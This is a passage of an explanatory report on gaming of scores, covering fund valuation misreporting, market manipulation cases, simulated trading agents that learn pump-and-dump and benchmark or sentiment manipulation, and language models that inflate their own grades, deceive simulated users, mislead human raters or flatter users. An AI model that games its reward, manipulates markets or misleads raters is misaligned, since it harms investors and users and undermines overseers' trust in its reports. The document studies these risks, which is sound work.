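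A learning algorithm may leave no such evidence. If a policy's reward is its total cash profit, including profits on contracts, training can strengthen a habit of buying before settlements, just as it strengthened late buying at the example fund. The developers may not know that the policy moves the closing price. A prosecutor might find that they trained the policy to make profits, but find no evidence that anyone decided to manipulate the market.

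Some rules depend less on purpose. Under *Use of Market-On-Close Facilities*, guidance from Canada's investment regulator, CIRO, a firm could be breaking the rules if it "knows or ought reasonably to know" that an order could be expected to create an artificial price. This test seems easier to apply to a trained policy, because a regulator can ask what the policy's owner should have noticed in testing. The guidance concerns orders for the closing auction and doesn't discuss learning algorithms, so it's uncertain how far the test would reach.

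Zhang suggests that regulators could limit the size of contract positions wherever the benchmark is easy to move, much as competition law often limits market concentration before anyone misbehaves. The incentive to push a price depends on the position and the market, so such a limit works the same way whether the trader is a person or a program.

An owner can also look for evidence of purpose by simulating the same afternoon twice, once with the policy holding contracts that settle at the close and once without them. If the policy buys heavily before the close only when it holds the contracts, an owner who has seen that result would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know.

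## What managers do when they estimate the value of their own assets

The banks that submitted LIBOR estimates could move a benchmark without trading anything, and many fund managers can move their own returns the same way. When nobody has traded a bond or a loan for weeks, someone has to estimate its value, and that person often works for the firm whose pay depends on the estimate.

### Three levels of fair value

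US accounting rules sort fair values by the kind of information behind them. A Level 1 value is a quoted price for the identical asset in an active market, such as a share's closing price. For a Level 2 value, the manager adjusts market data that outsiders can check, for example by valuing a bond that didn't trade today from the yields of similar bonds that did. A Level 3 value depends on inputs that outsiders can't observe, such as the manager's own forecast of a borrower's profits.

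Managers have more room for judgement when an asset trades less often, because they have to replace missing prices with assumptions. Most corporate bonds trade rarely, and through dealers rather than on an exchange. *Market transparency and the marking precision of bond mutual fund managers* (Cici, Gündüz and colleagues, 2014) explains that dealers and pricing services estimate a bond's value from recent trades, customers' orders and the prices of related securities. A dealer who sold the bond yesterday knows more about its value than one who hasn't traded it for months, so two honest funds can report different prices on the same day.

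They measured this disagreement among US mutual funds around July 2002, when a new system called TRACE began to publish bond trade prices in stages. For each bond that at least three funds held, they calculated the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the funds' month-end valuations. For large bonds from financially strong companies, the gap shrank by 20 to 83 percent once trade prices became public. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore probably arose because funds didn't know the trade prices. Disagreement can return when markets are in trouble. Morningstar (2021) found especially wide differences between funds' bond prices at the end of March 2020, early in the pandemic.

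### What it costs to move an estimate

The manager of the example fund overpaid for shares to raise their price. A manager who estimates the value of an asset can raise the estimate without trading, and so avoids that cost. In the earlier example of loans that could honestly be valued at anywhere from 94 to 98 percent of face value, raising the mark from 96 to 98 adds 2.1 percent to the quarter's return.

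A markup raises the reported return only once. Next quarter the loans start at 98, and a manager who leaves them there reports no extra gain. Any overvaluation also lowers a later return, at the latest when the borrower repays or the fund sells the loan. But a fee charged as a percentage of assets depends on the level of the marks, so a manager paid that way gains for as long as the marks stay high.

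The main cost is the risk of getting caught. In Jylhä (2011), in *Hedge Fund Return Misreporting*, the probability that someone catches a manager who overstates a return by m is

1 − exp(−κm²)

where κ measures how easy misreporting is to detect. For small overstatements this is roughly κm², so the risk grows with the square of m, while the new money that a higher return attracts grows only in proportion to m. A small enough overstatement therefore always pays.

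Suppose a $1 billion fund charges a 2 percent fee, and each extra percentage point of reported return brings in new money worth 1 percent of assets. Let κ be 100 and the penalty $50 million. Overstating a return by one percentage point earns $200,000 in extra fees but carries a 1 percent chance of the penalty, an expected cost of about $500,000. Overstating it by 0.2 points earns $40,000 at an expected cost of $20,000. A designer who relies on penalties should therefore expect many small distortions rather than a few large ones.

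### The missing small losses

A small overstatement helps a manager most when it turns a loss into a gain. Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, looked for this in more than 215,000 monthly returns from over 4,200 hedge funds between 1994 and 2005 (Vanderbilt University, *Hedge fund study reveals distorted reporting*, 2008). They compared the number of returns in each narrow band with the number expected from a smooth distribution, and found far more small gains than small losses. Nearly 10 percent of the returns looked distorted.

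The gap disappeared in the three months leading up to an audit, when a false mark is more likely to be discovered. It also disappeared when Bollen and Pool looked at returns over two months instead of one. A fund that reports a 0.2 percent loss as a 0.1 percent gain later has to report 0.3 points less than it earns. If it does so the next month, the two-month return is correct.

Incentive fees can produce the same gap without any misreporting. Hedge funds usually report returns after fees, and Jorion and Schwarz, in *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting?*, point out that funds charge incentive fees on gains but not on losses. A 20 percent fee shrinks gains between 0 and 1 percent into the range from 0 to 0.8 percent, which packs them 25 percent more densely just above zero, while losses stay where they were. After Jorion and Schwarz added the fees back, the gap vanished for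 funds that mainly buy and short-sell shares. For funds with less liquid assets, it shrank considerably but remained.

In *Discontinuities in Returns*, Chan (2021) used confidential filings from Australian pension funds to find another cause of the gap. The filings separate income, such as dividends and interest, from changes in the value of the assets. If managers were inflating valuations, the changes in value should show the gap, but they didn't. The gap appeared only when Chan added income, because funds with larger capital losses also received more income relative to their assets. This was enough to lift some small losses above zero. US listed shares showed the same gap, and no manager could have misreported their returns because they come from market closing prices.

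So a shortage of small losses isn't proof of misreporting. But fees and dividends don't easily explain why the gap closed before audits, since funds have both in those months too. *The Valuation of Hedge Funds' Equity Positions* (Cici, Kempf and Puetz, 2013) provides more direct evidence. It compared the values hedge fund firms reported for shares they held with the shares' closing prices. About 7 percent of positions didn't match, and firms with more mismatches had a larger gap around zero in their returns. Mismatches also became more common after a firm began reporting its returns to a commercial database, where potential investors could see them. Jylhä found a larger gap at young funds, at funds where new money depended strongly on performance, and in months when money was coming in. Misreporting probably explains some of the missing losses, but the original figure of nearly 10 percent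 is likely too high.

### Gains saved for December

Hedge funds typically charge their incentive fee once a year, and only on returns above a threshold. Often the fund must also recover any past losses first. By the end of November, a manager has a good idea of whether a higher December return would increase the fee.

Agarwal, Daniel and Naik found in *Do Hedge Funds Manage Their Reported Returns?* (2011) that December returns were unusually high at funds with the most to gain. In their 2009 working paper, which covers 11,305 funds from 1994 to 2006, the average fund returned 1.15 percent a month. Returns were about 1.1 percentage points higher in December than in other months, and still 0.44 points higher after the researchers removed the part market movements could explain. Hedge fund returns didn't rise noticeably at other quarter-ends, so owning shares whose prices mutual funds were pushing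 up at the end of each quarter can explain very little of the December rise.

The size of the rise, after the same adjustment, varied with the manager's incentives and opportunities:

| What differed between funds | Group with the larger rise | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Position at the end of November | Well above the fee threshold: +0.70 points | Well below it: −0.26 points |
| Wait before investors can withdraw | Short: +0.59 | Long: +0.33 |
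| Volatility of returns | High: +0.66 | Low: +0.21 |
| Liquidity of assets | Low: +0.56 | High: +0.33 |

A manager could produce a high December return by borrowing from January, as the example fund does when it pushes up a closing price. Or the manager could save returns by reporting less than the fund earned earlier in the year and adding the rest in December, before the annual audit. Agarwal and colleagues found strong evidence of saving and only weak evidence of borrowing. They measured savings only indirectly, using the fund's positive return for the year so far.

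If saving is the main explanation, much of the December rise doesn't inflate the annual return. Saving still benefits the manager, because the reserve can cover a bad month, and Agarwal and colleagues found that funds with more positive months attract more money. But the fund pays investors who leave in July less than their stake is worth.

### Different prices for the same bond

Moving gains from good months to bad ones also makes a fund look safer. Suppose a manager always reports the average of this month's true return and last month's. The long-run average return stays the same, but if true returns are independent from month to month, reported volatility falls by 29 percent. The Sharpe ratio, a common performance measure that divides the average return above cash by volatility, therefore rises by 41 percent. A designer who checks only whether marks are too high on average would miss this.

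Stale prices can make returns look smooth even when managers don't intend it. To distinguish this from deliberate smoothing, Cici, Gibson and Merrick (2011), in *Missing the marks?*, compared the month-end prices that different mutual funds reported for the same corporate bond. A stale market affects every holder of a bond, so a link between a fund's reported prices and its own recent performance should reflect the fund's choices. In data from 1995 to 2006, funds tended to report relatively high prices after lagging their benchmark and relatively low ones after beating it, which is consistent with smoothing. The pattern was strongest at funds that held the hardest bonds to value and didn't say clearly how they valued them.

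US insurers have a different incentive, because a large enough fall in a bond's value can force them to record a loss, which may reduce the capital that regulators count. They must also disclose each security's fair value, its level in the fair value hierarchy and the source of the value. *Strategic estimation of asset fair values* (Hanley, Jagolinzer and Nikolova, 2018) used these disclosures to compare each insurer's value for a security with the consensus among all insurers holding it.

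Insurers reported higher values when they made the estimate themselves, whichever level they assigned to it. Those with stronger reasons to look financially healthy were more likely to report inflated values. Some publicly traded insurers labelled their inflated estimates Level 2, which suggests more outside evidence than Level 3 and may have hidden the inflation. The consensus seems to be a fair yardstick, because in *Fair Value Opinion Shopping or Unbiased Reporting?*, Hanley and colleagues found that for bonds with available prices, the most common value didn't differ significantly from the price of large year-end sales.

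Insurers valued only about 5.6 percent of their fixed-income securities themselves and took the other values from outside sources that they could choose. *Fair Value Opinion Shopping or Unbiased Reporting?* tracks 655 insurers from 2014 to 2017 and finds that they changed the source for 12.4 percent of securities on average. They were less likely to correct a value that had been too high than one that had been too low, and switching to a higher price made them less likely to record a loss. Many switches brought values closer to the consensus, so a switch by itself isn't evidence of manipulation. But an outside price offers less protection against manipulation if the person judged on it can choose who supplies it.

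### Private equity funds raising money

A private equity manager buys companies with one fund and, a few years later, asks investors to commit money to the next. The first fund usually still owns some of its companies at that point, so investors have to judge it partly on the manager's own estimates of what those companies are worth.

Barber and Yasuda (2017), in *Interim fund performance and fundraising in private equity*, found that a fund's interim performance strongly affects how much its manager raises, especially if the manager lacks an established reputation. Managers tended to raise money when their current fund's performance was at its peak. Some of these peaks follow the sale of a successful company, which gives investors a real price. Others seem to come from managers' own valuations of companies they still hold. In their 2014 working paper, Barber and Yasuda found that markdowns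 became larger and more frequent after fundraising, especially at small, young and little-known firms.

The later markdowns could have another cause. A study summarized on CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019), a Columbia Law School site, found no inflated valuations when it examined individual deals. Its explanation is that managers invest slowly at first and then feel pressure to spend the remaining money before they raise the next fund. If they rush into worse purchases, performance could fall later even if every valuation was honest when it was made.

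Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2019), in *Do private equity funds manipulate reported returns?*, found that some poorly performing managers inflated returns while raising money, but that these managers were less likely to raise another fund. They took this as a sign that investors can see through the inflation. The best performers seemed to understate the value of their assets.

Weak managers often fail to raise money anyway, so their failure alone doesn't show that investors spotted the false marks. Even if investors do spot them, managers may still have to inflate their marks. If investors subtract 5 percent from every weak manager's marks, they will assume that an honest weak manager who reports 100 has only 95. The example fund faces the same problem when the market expects it to buy at quarter-end.

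### JPMorgan's choice within the range

In early 2012, traders in JPMorgan's chief investment office in London held credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The net size of their portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later, according to a US Senate investigation published in 2013.

Dealers quote a price to buy such a contract and a higher price to sell it. The traders had usually marked their positions near the midpoint. As losses grew in the first quarter, they began to choose prices closer to the end of the range that made the losses look smaller. By 16 March, the difference from the midpoint was $432 million according to a trader's own spreadsheet, and one trader told another on a recorded call that day that it was "getting idiotic".

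At the end of March, the office reported a loss of $719 million for the year so far. At midpoint prices, the loss would have been about $1.2 billion. The difference was about a third of one percent of the portfolio's net size, so small changes in the marks were enough to hide a large loss.

The traders influenced their score by choosing an estimate, without needing to change the dealers' quotes or the bank's rules. In May, the bank reviewed the marks internally and accepted them as consistent with industry practice. But in July, after going through recorded calls and messages, the bank said it had lost confidence in the traders' marks and cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million.

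Warning signs appeared outside the recordings. JPMorgan's investment bank held some of the same contracts and marked them closer to the midpoint. Firms on the other side of the trades disputed how much collateral they owed because their valuations differed from the office's. In 2013, JPMorgan paid about $920 million to settle with US and UK regulators. US prosecutors charged two former traders but dropped the charges in 2017.

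### Infinity Q's changes to the model

Infinity Q Capital Management, a New York firm, ran a mutual fund and a hedge fund that held complex swaps, many of them bets on how much market prices would fluctuate. Few of these contracts had a market price. The firm told investors that it used an independent pricing service to value them.

But the firm's founder, James Velissaris, could change how the service valued the swaps. In its 2022 complaint, the SEC alleged that from at least 2017 until February 2021, Velissaris altered the inputs to the service's model and manipulated its code. It put his share of the profits at more than $26 million and alleged that at times in 2020 the funds were worth half of what investors had been told. Prosecutors also accused Velissaris of giving the auditor falsified documents.

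Velissaris fed false inputs to the scoring rule and also changed the rule itself by altering its code. The JPMorgan traders didn't need to do either, but they could move a mark only so far before it left the range between the bid and ask prices. False inputs and changed formulas have no such limit. In February 2021, after the SEC had questioned the valuations, the mutual fund, which had reported assets of roughly $1.7 billion, stopped letting investors withdraw their money. Velissaris pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2022 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2023.

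An AI agent that sends data to an outside valuation model could be in much the same position as Velissaris. The agent's designer should check who can edit the contract terms, the settings and the code before relying on the model's independence.

### Loans that nobody trades

Private credit funds lend directly to companies and usually keep the loans until the borrower repays. Most of these loans have no regular market price, so the lender often values them with its own model, typically once a quarter.

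Regulators have mostly found weak valuation procedures rather than evidence that the valuations are systematically too high. SEC examiners warned in 2020 that some private fund managers had not followed the valuation methods they described to investors, and that in some cases overvalued holdings had led to excessive fees. In March 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed how firms value private assets, including private debt. It found that firms generally recognized the conflict of interest when a manager's fees or pay depend on a valuation. They were less careful about recording other conflicts, such as using valuations to market a new fund or to borrow against a fund's assets.

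The UK review also found that many firms had no clear rules for when an event should trigger a new valuation between the regular dates. A manager can exploit this by delaying a revaluation. If a borrower misses a payment in February and the manager doesn't revalue the loan until the end of March, the fund uses the old valuation for weeks. Investors who join the fund in that time overpay, and those who leave receive too much. As when a fund manager postpones a sale until after quarter-end, there is no suspicious action to find.

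The UK review covered how firms value assets but not what those assets later sold for, so it can't show how wrong the valuations were.

### When a quoted price is the worse estimate

Taking all discretion away from managers would make some valuations too low. A fund that has to sell a bond overnight to repay its investors may get much less than it would in an orderly sale, and other holders who copy that price will understate the value of their own bonds. The three levels allow for this because they depend on how active the market is. A holder who judges that trading in a bond has mostly stopped can move it to Level 3 and rely more on a model.

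Valuing assets at low market prices can also cause harm outside the accounts. In *An elusive panacea?*, Lepore, Tanaka and colleagues modelled life insurers that must meet regulators' capital requirements. Market-based valuations can make these insurers sell assets when prices are already falling. But valuing assets at their original cost encourages insurers to take risks at their policyholders' expense. Mixing the two methods wasn't better in every case.

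Whether a manager's estimate is more accurate than a quoted price depends on how noisy the price is and how biased the manager is. Suppose the typical error for a thinly traded loan is 8 points for a quoted price and 4 points for an honest model. The average squared error is then 8² = 64 for the quote and 4² = 16 for the model. If the manager adds a bias of b points, the model's average squared error rises to 16 + b², which is still lower than the quote's as long as b is below √48, or about 6.9 points.

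For a whole portfolio, a much smaller bias is enough to make a manager's models less accurate than quoted prices. If a fund holds 25 equal loans and the errors are independent, most of the errors cancel out. The typical error for the portfolio is 1.6 points with quoted prices and 0.8 with models used honestly. If the manager biases every valuation in the same direction, that bias doesn't cancel, so quoted prices become more accurate once it exceeds about 1.4 points.

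In a panic, forced sales push many quoted prices down together, so their errors are no longer independent and don't cancel out. This makes the case for using the manager's model much stronger. But managers also have the largest losses to hide during a panic, and they usually help decide whether the market counts as panicked.

Long-term holders can reasonably argue that a temporary fall in market prices costs them less than it costs someone who must sell. Chodorow-Reich found that, outside the 2008–2009 crisis, life insurers' equity lost as little as 15 cents for each dollar that the bonds they held fell in value. During the crisis, it lost about the full dollar. A manager who left marks high in 2008 because the fund could wait for prices to recover would have been relying on an advantage that had largely disappeared.

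## What trading algorithms learn in simulated markets

Researchers have trained trading agents in simulated markets to see whether the agents learn to move prices without being told to, and several did. How much we can learn about real markets from these results depends on how the simulated market responds to orders and on what the reward includes.

### Fixed prices and prices that respond

Developers usually test a trading strategy with a backtest, which calculates what the strategy would have earned at recorded historical prices. The strategy's trades don't change those prices. If the policy that runs the example fund trained on a backtest, the share would close at $20 whether or not the policy bought on the last afternoon. Buying would earn nothing, so training wouldn't make the policy more likely to buy.

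*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) compared the two kinds of training directly. The simulated market had one stock and 900 ordinary traders, who each mixed three rules: buy when the price is below a fundamental value of 10,000, buy when the price has been rising, and trade at random. Mizuta then added an agent that could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing at each of 800 moments in a session.

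The agent began with a list of 800 actions and no strategy. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, started with 10,000 random lists. After each round it kept the 400 most profitable, replaced most of the others with combinations of those 400, and changed some actions at random. It ran 1,500 rounds, or 15 million simulated sessions.

When the agent's trades moved the price, the best list of trades was a pump-and-dump, which means pushing a price up and then selling to others at the higher price. The agent bought heavily near the start. The ordinary traders saw the price rising and kept it rising for a while, even though the agent was buying much less, and then the agent sold. When Mizuta repeated the search with prices that the agent's trades couldn't affect, the agent following the best list simply bought shares while they were cheaper than 10,000.

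The scoring rule explains the simple buying. Mizuta valued any shares left at the end of the session at 10,000 each, whatever the market price, so every share bought for less was a certain gain. The rule also meant that the agent couldn't raise its score by pushing up the market value of its unsold shares, as the example fund does. To profit from a higher price, it had to find buyers at that price.

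Mizuta ran the experiment only once. Every session used the same random numbers, so the search fitted its list of actions to one sequence of other traders' orders, and the list couldn't be tested on a new one. Mizuta aimed to show that a search can find manipulation when its designer never asked for it. One run is enough to show that, but not how often it would happen.

The comparison still suggests that an agent that learns only from its rewards has to experience its own price impact before it can learn to use it. But training on a backtest doesn't make an agent permanently safe. Suppose a policy learns from old records that shares tend to rise late in the day, so it buys then. Once it trades real money, its orders will push up the closing price, and if its training continues, it will start to earn rewards for doing so. A language model may also have learned about marking the close from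 its training text, so it wouldn't need to discover the tactic through rewards.

### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

Unlike Mizuta's agent, which made its money by trading, an agent with contracts that depend on a benchmark can lose money on its trades and still make a profit overall. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019) simulated this in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*. Ten ordinary traders and one manipulator trade a share worth around 100,000. The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price of all trades in a session, so larger trades count more. The manipulator can own or owe at most ten shares, but its outside contracts gain or lose 40 for every point the benchmark moves.

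The manipulator pushes the benchmark up by adding a fixed amount to every price at which it offers to buy or sell, and pushes it down by subtracting that amount. Shearer and colleagues let the manipulator choose this amount from 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000, and let the ordinary traders choose among five strategies. They looked for equilibria, meaning combinations in which nobody would gain by switching. In every equilibrium, the manipulator chose 2,500, about 2.5 percent of the share's usual value.

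As expected, the manipulator earned less from trading than an honest trader would have, but it more than made up the difference on its contracts. The ordinary traders also gained as a group, because the manipulator was offering them better prices than the share was worth. They had no reason to avoid or stop it. The people on the other side of the contracts, who weren't in the market, lost money.

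In that study the researchers wrote the manipulator's strategy themselves and left only its settings to be determined. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) also generated strategies with deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network. The manipulator again did worse in the market but gained significantly on the benchmark, and third parties bore the cost.

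This result is weak evidence about accidental manipulation, because the manipulator's goal included the contracts from the start. But it shows that a learning system will accept losses on its trades to earn more elsewhere, so a designer who looks only at the agent's trading profits could miss the manipulation. The simulated market was also very small, with eleven traders who dealt in single shares, and a benchmark that averages thousands of trades would be harder to move.

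### A profit that noise can hide

Tsaknaki and colleagues asked how much data an agent needs to find a profitable round trip in a market where they had already proved that one exists. In this market, a trade's permanent effect on the price grows with its size to the power 0.1, so an order 20 times as large moves the price only 35 percent further. Twenty small purchases therefore push the price up far more than one sale of the same total size pushes it down.

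The agent had 21 steps, began with no shares and had to finish with none. After 500 practice episodes it had settled on buying a little in each of the first 20 steps and selling everything in the last. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested it on 1,000 new episodes at each of three levels of volatility. They compared it with a trader that knew the correct formula for price impact but had to estimate the formula's constants from a sample of simulated orders. These are the average profits per episode, in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money:

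| Volatility per episode step | Learning agent | Formula, 500 orders | Formula, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | +11 (not significant) | −5,942 | −4,082 |
| 0.003 | +5 (significant) | −2,562 | +1 |
| 0.002 | +5 (significant) | −1,071 | +13 |

Knowing the formula didn't help much because the exponent is hard to estimate. Its true value was 0.1, but 500 orders gave estimates between 0.20 and 0.99, depending on volatility. The learning agent adjusted its trades directly, without estimating the exponent. With ten times as much data and the lowest volatility, the formula did better than the agent.

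The highest of the three volatility levels is the realistic one, because Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. The other two are roughly a fifth and an eighth as high, so the agent made a detectable profit only in markets much less volatile than Microsoft's.

In this model, volatility doesn't change the average profit from a given series of trades, but it makes the profit harder to detect. If the agent really earns 5 ten-thousandths per episode, confirming this at the highest volatility level would take about 30,000 test episodes, instead of the 1,000 in the study. An agent that learns from the same noisy results faces the same problem, so in a volatile market it may not discover a small gain from moving prices. However, a fast simulator can easily supply the extra episodes. The late purchase at the example fund is also much easier to learn from, because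 it raises the score by half a percent every time.

### What the reward counted

The reward that Tsaknaki and colleagues used in training was not the agent's cash profit. At each step it was

Sv − κv²

where v is the number of shares the agent buys (negative if it sells), S is the share price, including the effect of the agent's own trades, and κ sets the cost of trading quickly. The formula credits the agent with the value of its new shares at a price it has helped to raise, and never subtracts the money it paid for them. A sale counts as a loss.

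Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that an agent that cared only about the current step would therefore always buy, whether or not buying was profitable. When they put a minus sign in front of Sv, the agent sold in the early steps instead. In this market, selling first and buying back later is just as profitable on average as buying first. The sign in the reward determined which way the agent traded early on, and the rule that it must finish with no shares forced it to sell whatever it had bought. Together, the sign and the rule produce something that looks like a pump-and-dump even if the agent never learned that a pump-and-dump makes money.

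The profits in the table are still correct for the simulated market, because the tests counted the cash the agent paid and received. Its trades were also about the right size. The spread of its results implies that it bought around a twentieth of a share per step. By the paper's formula, the maximum expected profit from buying equal amounts for 20 steps and then selling everything is about 0.0005, and much larger purchases would have lost money. The reward doesn't obviously explain why the agent kept its purchases so small, so it may have learned something about costs. But the experiment's evidence that an agent rewarded for profit will find manipulation by itself is weaker than it first appears.

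The same check matters for Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), who report much larger gains in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*. Their market has 20,000 small investors who tend to buy after prices rise, and one institution with enough money to buy a quarter of the freely traded shares. A small neural network runs the institution, and an evolutionary search adjusts the network to raise the institution's total portfolio return over 2,000 trading days.

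The trained institution repeated the same cycle about nine times. It bought for around 26 days, then spent 38 days buying and selling at the same time, which in this model pushes the price up. It sold over the next 130 days and waited 28 days before starting again. Across 20 test runs it returned 37.7 percent on average and never lost money.

The trained institution made its gains by selling shares at prices it had pushed up. Its realised profit was 43.8 percent, which is more than its total return, so its unsold shares lowered its score. The paper doesn't state how it valued shares left at the end, but its results suggest that it used the last market price. A comparison strategy that bought every day and never sold had a realised profit of zero and a total return of −33.4 percent, so its unsold shares must have lost value. If so, the institution could also have earned a high return without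 selling, by pushing up the last day's price while holding a lot of shares.

The main text gives the portfolio's return as the only reward, but the supplement describes a version trained without a "cycle bonus", which implies that the main agent received extra reward for completing cycles. The version without the bonus still produced 6 to 11 cycles and earned more, so the strategy didn't need the bonus to be profitable.

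The title's claim about square-root impact has less support. Zhou and colleagues found that the cycles disappear under linear impact, but only in a simplified set of equations, and they don't report retraining the institution in a market with linear impact. They also contradict themselves about that case, writing in one passage that linear impact makes the small investors' market unstable and in another that it makes the market always stable. Institutions with too little capital to sustain a cycle in the equations still made a profit in the full simulation, so an agent may be harmful even if its trades don't form a regular cycle.

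### Moving a price with words

An agent can also move a price by posting on social media. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), an agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and a mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive. The language model Llama 3.2 turned the mood into a social media post about the share. About once a minute, a second trading program read a sample of posts, classified their sentiment and traded in line with it.

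The simulated market replayed real Nasdaq orders for nine securities over five days. The agent had two outputs and wasn't told what either did. Its reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio since its last action, so it gained as soon as the price of its shares rose, even if it didn't sell them.

The agent's average profit rose 50 percent, from about $533 to $803 per session, when posting was switched on, and it earned more on seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to steer the other program through its posts. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites the 50 percent figure as evidence that agents can learn to move prices.

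The figures behind that conclusion are less convincing. The program that read the posts lost only about $2.50 more per session than before, which can't account for the agent's extra $270. The program's trades might have moved the market price in the agent's favour, since a 27-cent move would be worth $270 on the agent's maximum holding of 1,000 shares, but Byrd doesn't trace where the money came from.

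The improvement could also be luck. Byrd ran 20 trials per security, and for most securities the profits varied by well over $1,000 from trial to trial. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the $270 improvement is about $200. Comparing matching days might give a more precise estimate, but Byrd reports no significance test.

Finally, Byrd tested the agent on the same hour of data it had trained on. In an earlier test without the second program, the agent earned an average of $518 in its training hour and only $20 in a later half-hour of the same day. Most of what it had learned evidently applied only to that hour, and the same may be true of what it learned about posting.

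Even so, the set-up shows how easily a designer can give an agent a second way to raise its score, as letting it publish its research would. When a trading agent can write posts with a language model, training can strengthen any kind of post that happens to come before a gain, so adding the model may be less harmless than it looks.

### Did the simulated market supply the opportunity?

These agents found manipulation in large part because the researchers had built markets that reward it. In Mizuta's market, traders could give recent price trends a weight of up to 100 but fundamental value a weight of at most 1, so most of them would buy in response to almost any price rise. Byrd's second program treated whatever it read as accurate, however often it lost money as a result.

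In Zhou and colleagues' simulated market, price impact follows a square-root law and fades by about 1 percent a day. Gatheral's work implies that this combination allows profitable round trips. Tsaknaki and colleagues state that learning doesn't create opportunities for manipulation where none exist.

Mizuta checked that the simulated prices behaved like real ones in two respects. Extreme moves were more common than in a normal distribution, and volatile periods tended to cluster. But many kinds of market produce these patterns, so matching them doesn't show that a pump-and-dump would work on a real exchange.

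Real traders also learn, and one who keeps buying at the top of a pump will eventually stop or run out of money. Byrd suggests replacing the second program with one that can learn to rely less on the posts.

The objection is weakest for benchmarks. In the 2019 model, the ordinary traders could change their strategies in response to the manipulator, but the manipulation survived because they gained from it, so it didn't depend on fooling anyone. Real markets also contain this kind of opportunity, as the prosecuted cases and the quarter-end fund data show. We therefore know that a score based on a closing price can be manipulated, and the simulations show that a program can find ways to do this by trial and error. They don't show whether an agent could profit at all from a pump-and-dump or a round trip in a real market.

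Nobody has measured how often trading agents do any of this with real money. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, treats simulated markets mainly as a way to generate hypotheses, and notes that there are no studies of how large numbers of these agents together affect prices. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied market-wide measures, such as how closely different agents' positions move together, to live trading by agents. Mizuta's experiment suggests caution about the agents already in use, because if their developers tested them only on historical prices, those tests could not have shown how the agents' own orders affect the market.

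## What AI models do when they can influence their own grades

Few AI models trade shares, but most learn partly from scores. A language model's grade in training may come from the model itself, from a person or another model that reads its answer, or from a program that tests its code. Researchers sometimes plant a loophole in one of these graders to see whether a model learns to use it. Those experiments show what training can produce, but not how often models learn to exploit their graders when nobody plants a loophole. Evidence on that comes from ordinary training runs and from models in public use, and it is patchier.

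### Grades the model gives itself

Africa and Ting tested what a model does when it can choose its own reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference version.

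The models received rewards in three ways. In the first version, the reward was the true score. In the second, the model also graded itself between 0 and 1, but the reward was still the true score. In the third, the reward was the model's own grade.

When Llama's reward was its own grade, it ended up giving its summaries about 0.95, while their true score was around 0.05. Rewarding it with the true score instead produced summaries that scored about 0.20. The summaries got worse under self-grading because the reward no longer depended on them. They were also unlikely to recover, because the training method learns from the difference between each reward and a running average of recent ones, and that difference almost disappears once every grade is close to 1.

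The models inflated their grades even when the grades didn't affect their reward. They graded their summaries about 0.55 above the true score in that case, compared with 0.92 when the grades counted, so the link to the reward added about 0.37. Even the 0.55 may overstate the inflation, because a good summary that uses different words from the reference summary gets a low ROUGE score.

Grade inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20, and Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate more when a task is ambiguous. But inflation can't exceed the gap between the true score and 1. A model that judges 80 percent of reviews correctly and always gives itself full marks inflates its grade by 0.20, so the lower inflation on reviews might partly reflect better work. Models can also learn a task while cheating. Mistral still got 75 percent of its sums right while it inflated its grades.

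Africa and Ting also proved that patience doesn't remove this incentive. If full marks are always available and honest work earns at most r, an agent that chooses honest work for one step gives up at least 1 − r in reward and gains no later advantage, however much weight it gives the future. A patient manager at the example fund has no reason to push up a closing price because the price falls back the next day, whereas nothing corrects the grade in the self-grading set-up.

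A model can learn to praise itself even if it isn't rewarded for grading generously. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, describes a toy project in which a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rated each of its answers from 0 to 9. The rating became the answer's reward, but the rating step was rewarded only for giving a valid number. The 60 training runs produced very different models. Some claimed to have feelings, one wrote strings of hyphenated words, and one filled its answers with claims that they deserved "a full Band 10/10". That last model had learned to write answers it would rate highly, which is much like flattering a human judge.

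### Raters the model can sway

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on the reactions of simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). The chatbots learned to encourage users' harmful habits and to claim that failed bookings had gone through. In one version, only 2 percent of the users responded well to manipulation. The chatbots learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would have shown little sign of the problem. Managers who pump thinly traded shares similarly target the prices that are easiest to move.

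Language models played the users in that study. Wen and colleagues used real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), and gave them only a few minutes to judge each answer. After training on human preferences, the models weren't correct more often, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming tasks.

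The clearest case from ordinary use came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the reward signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial before release seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update. Because the update combined several changes, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

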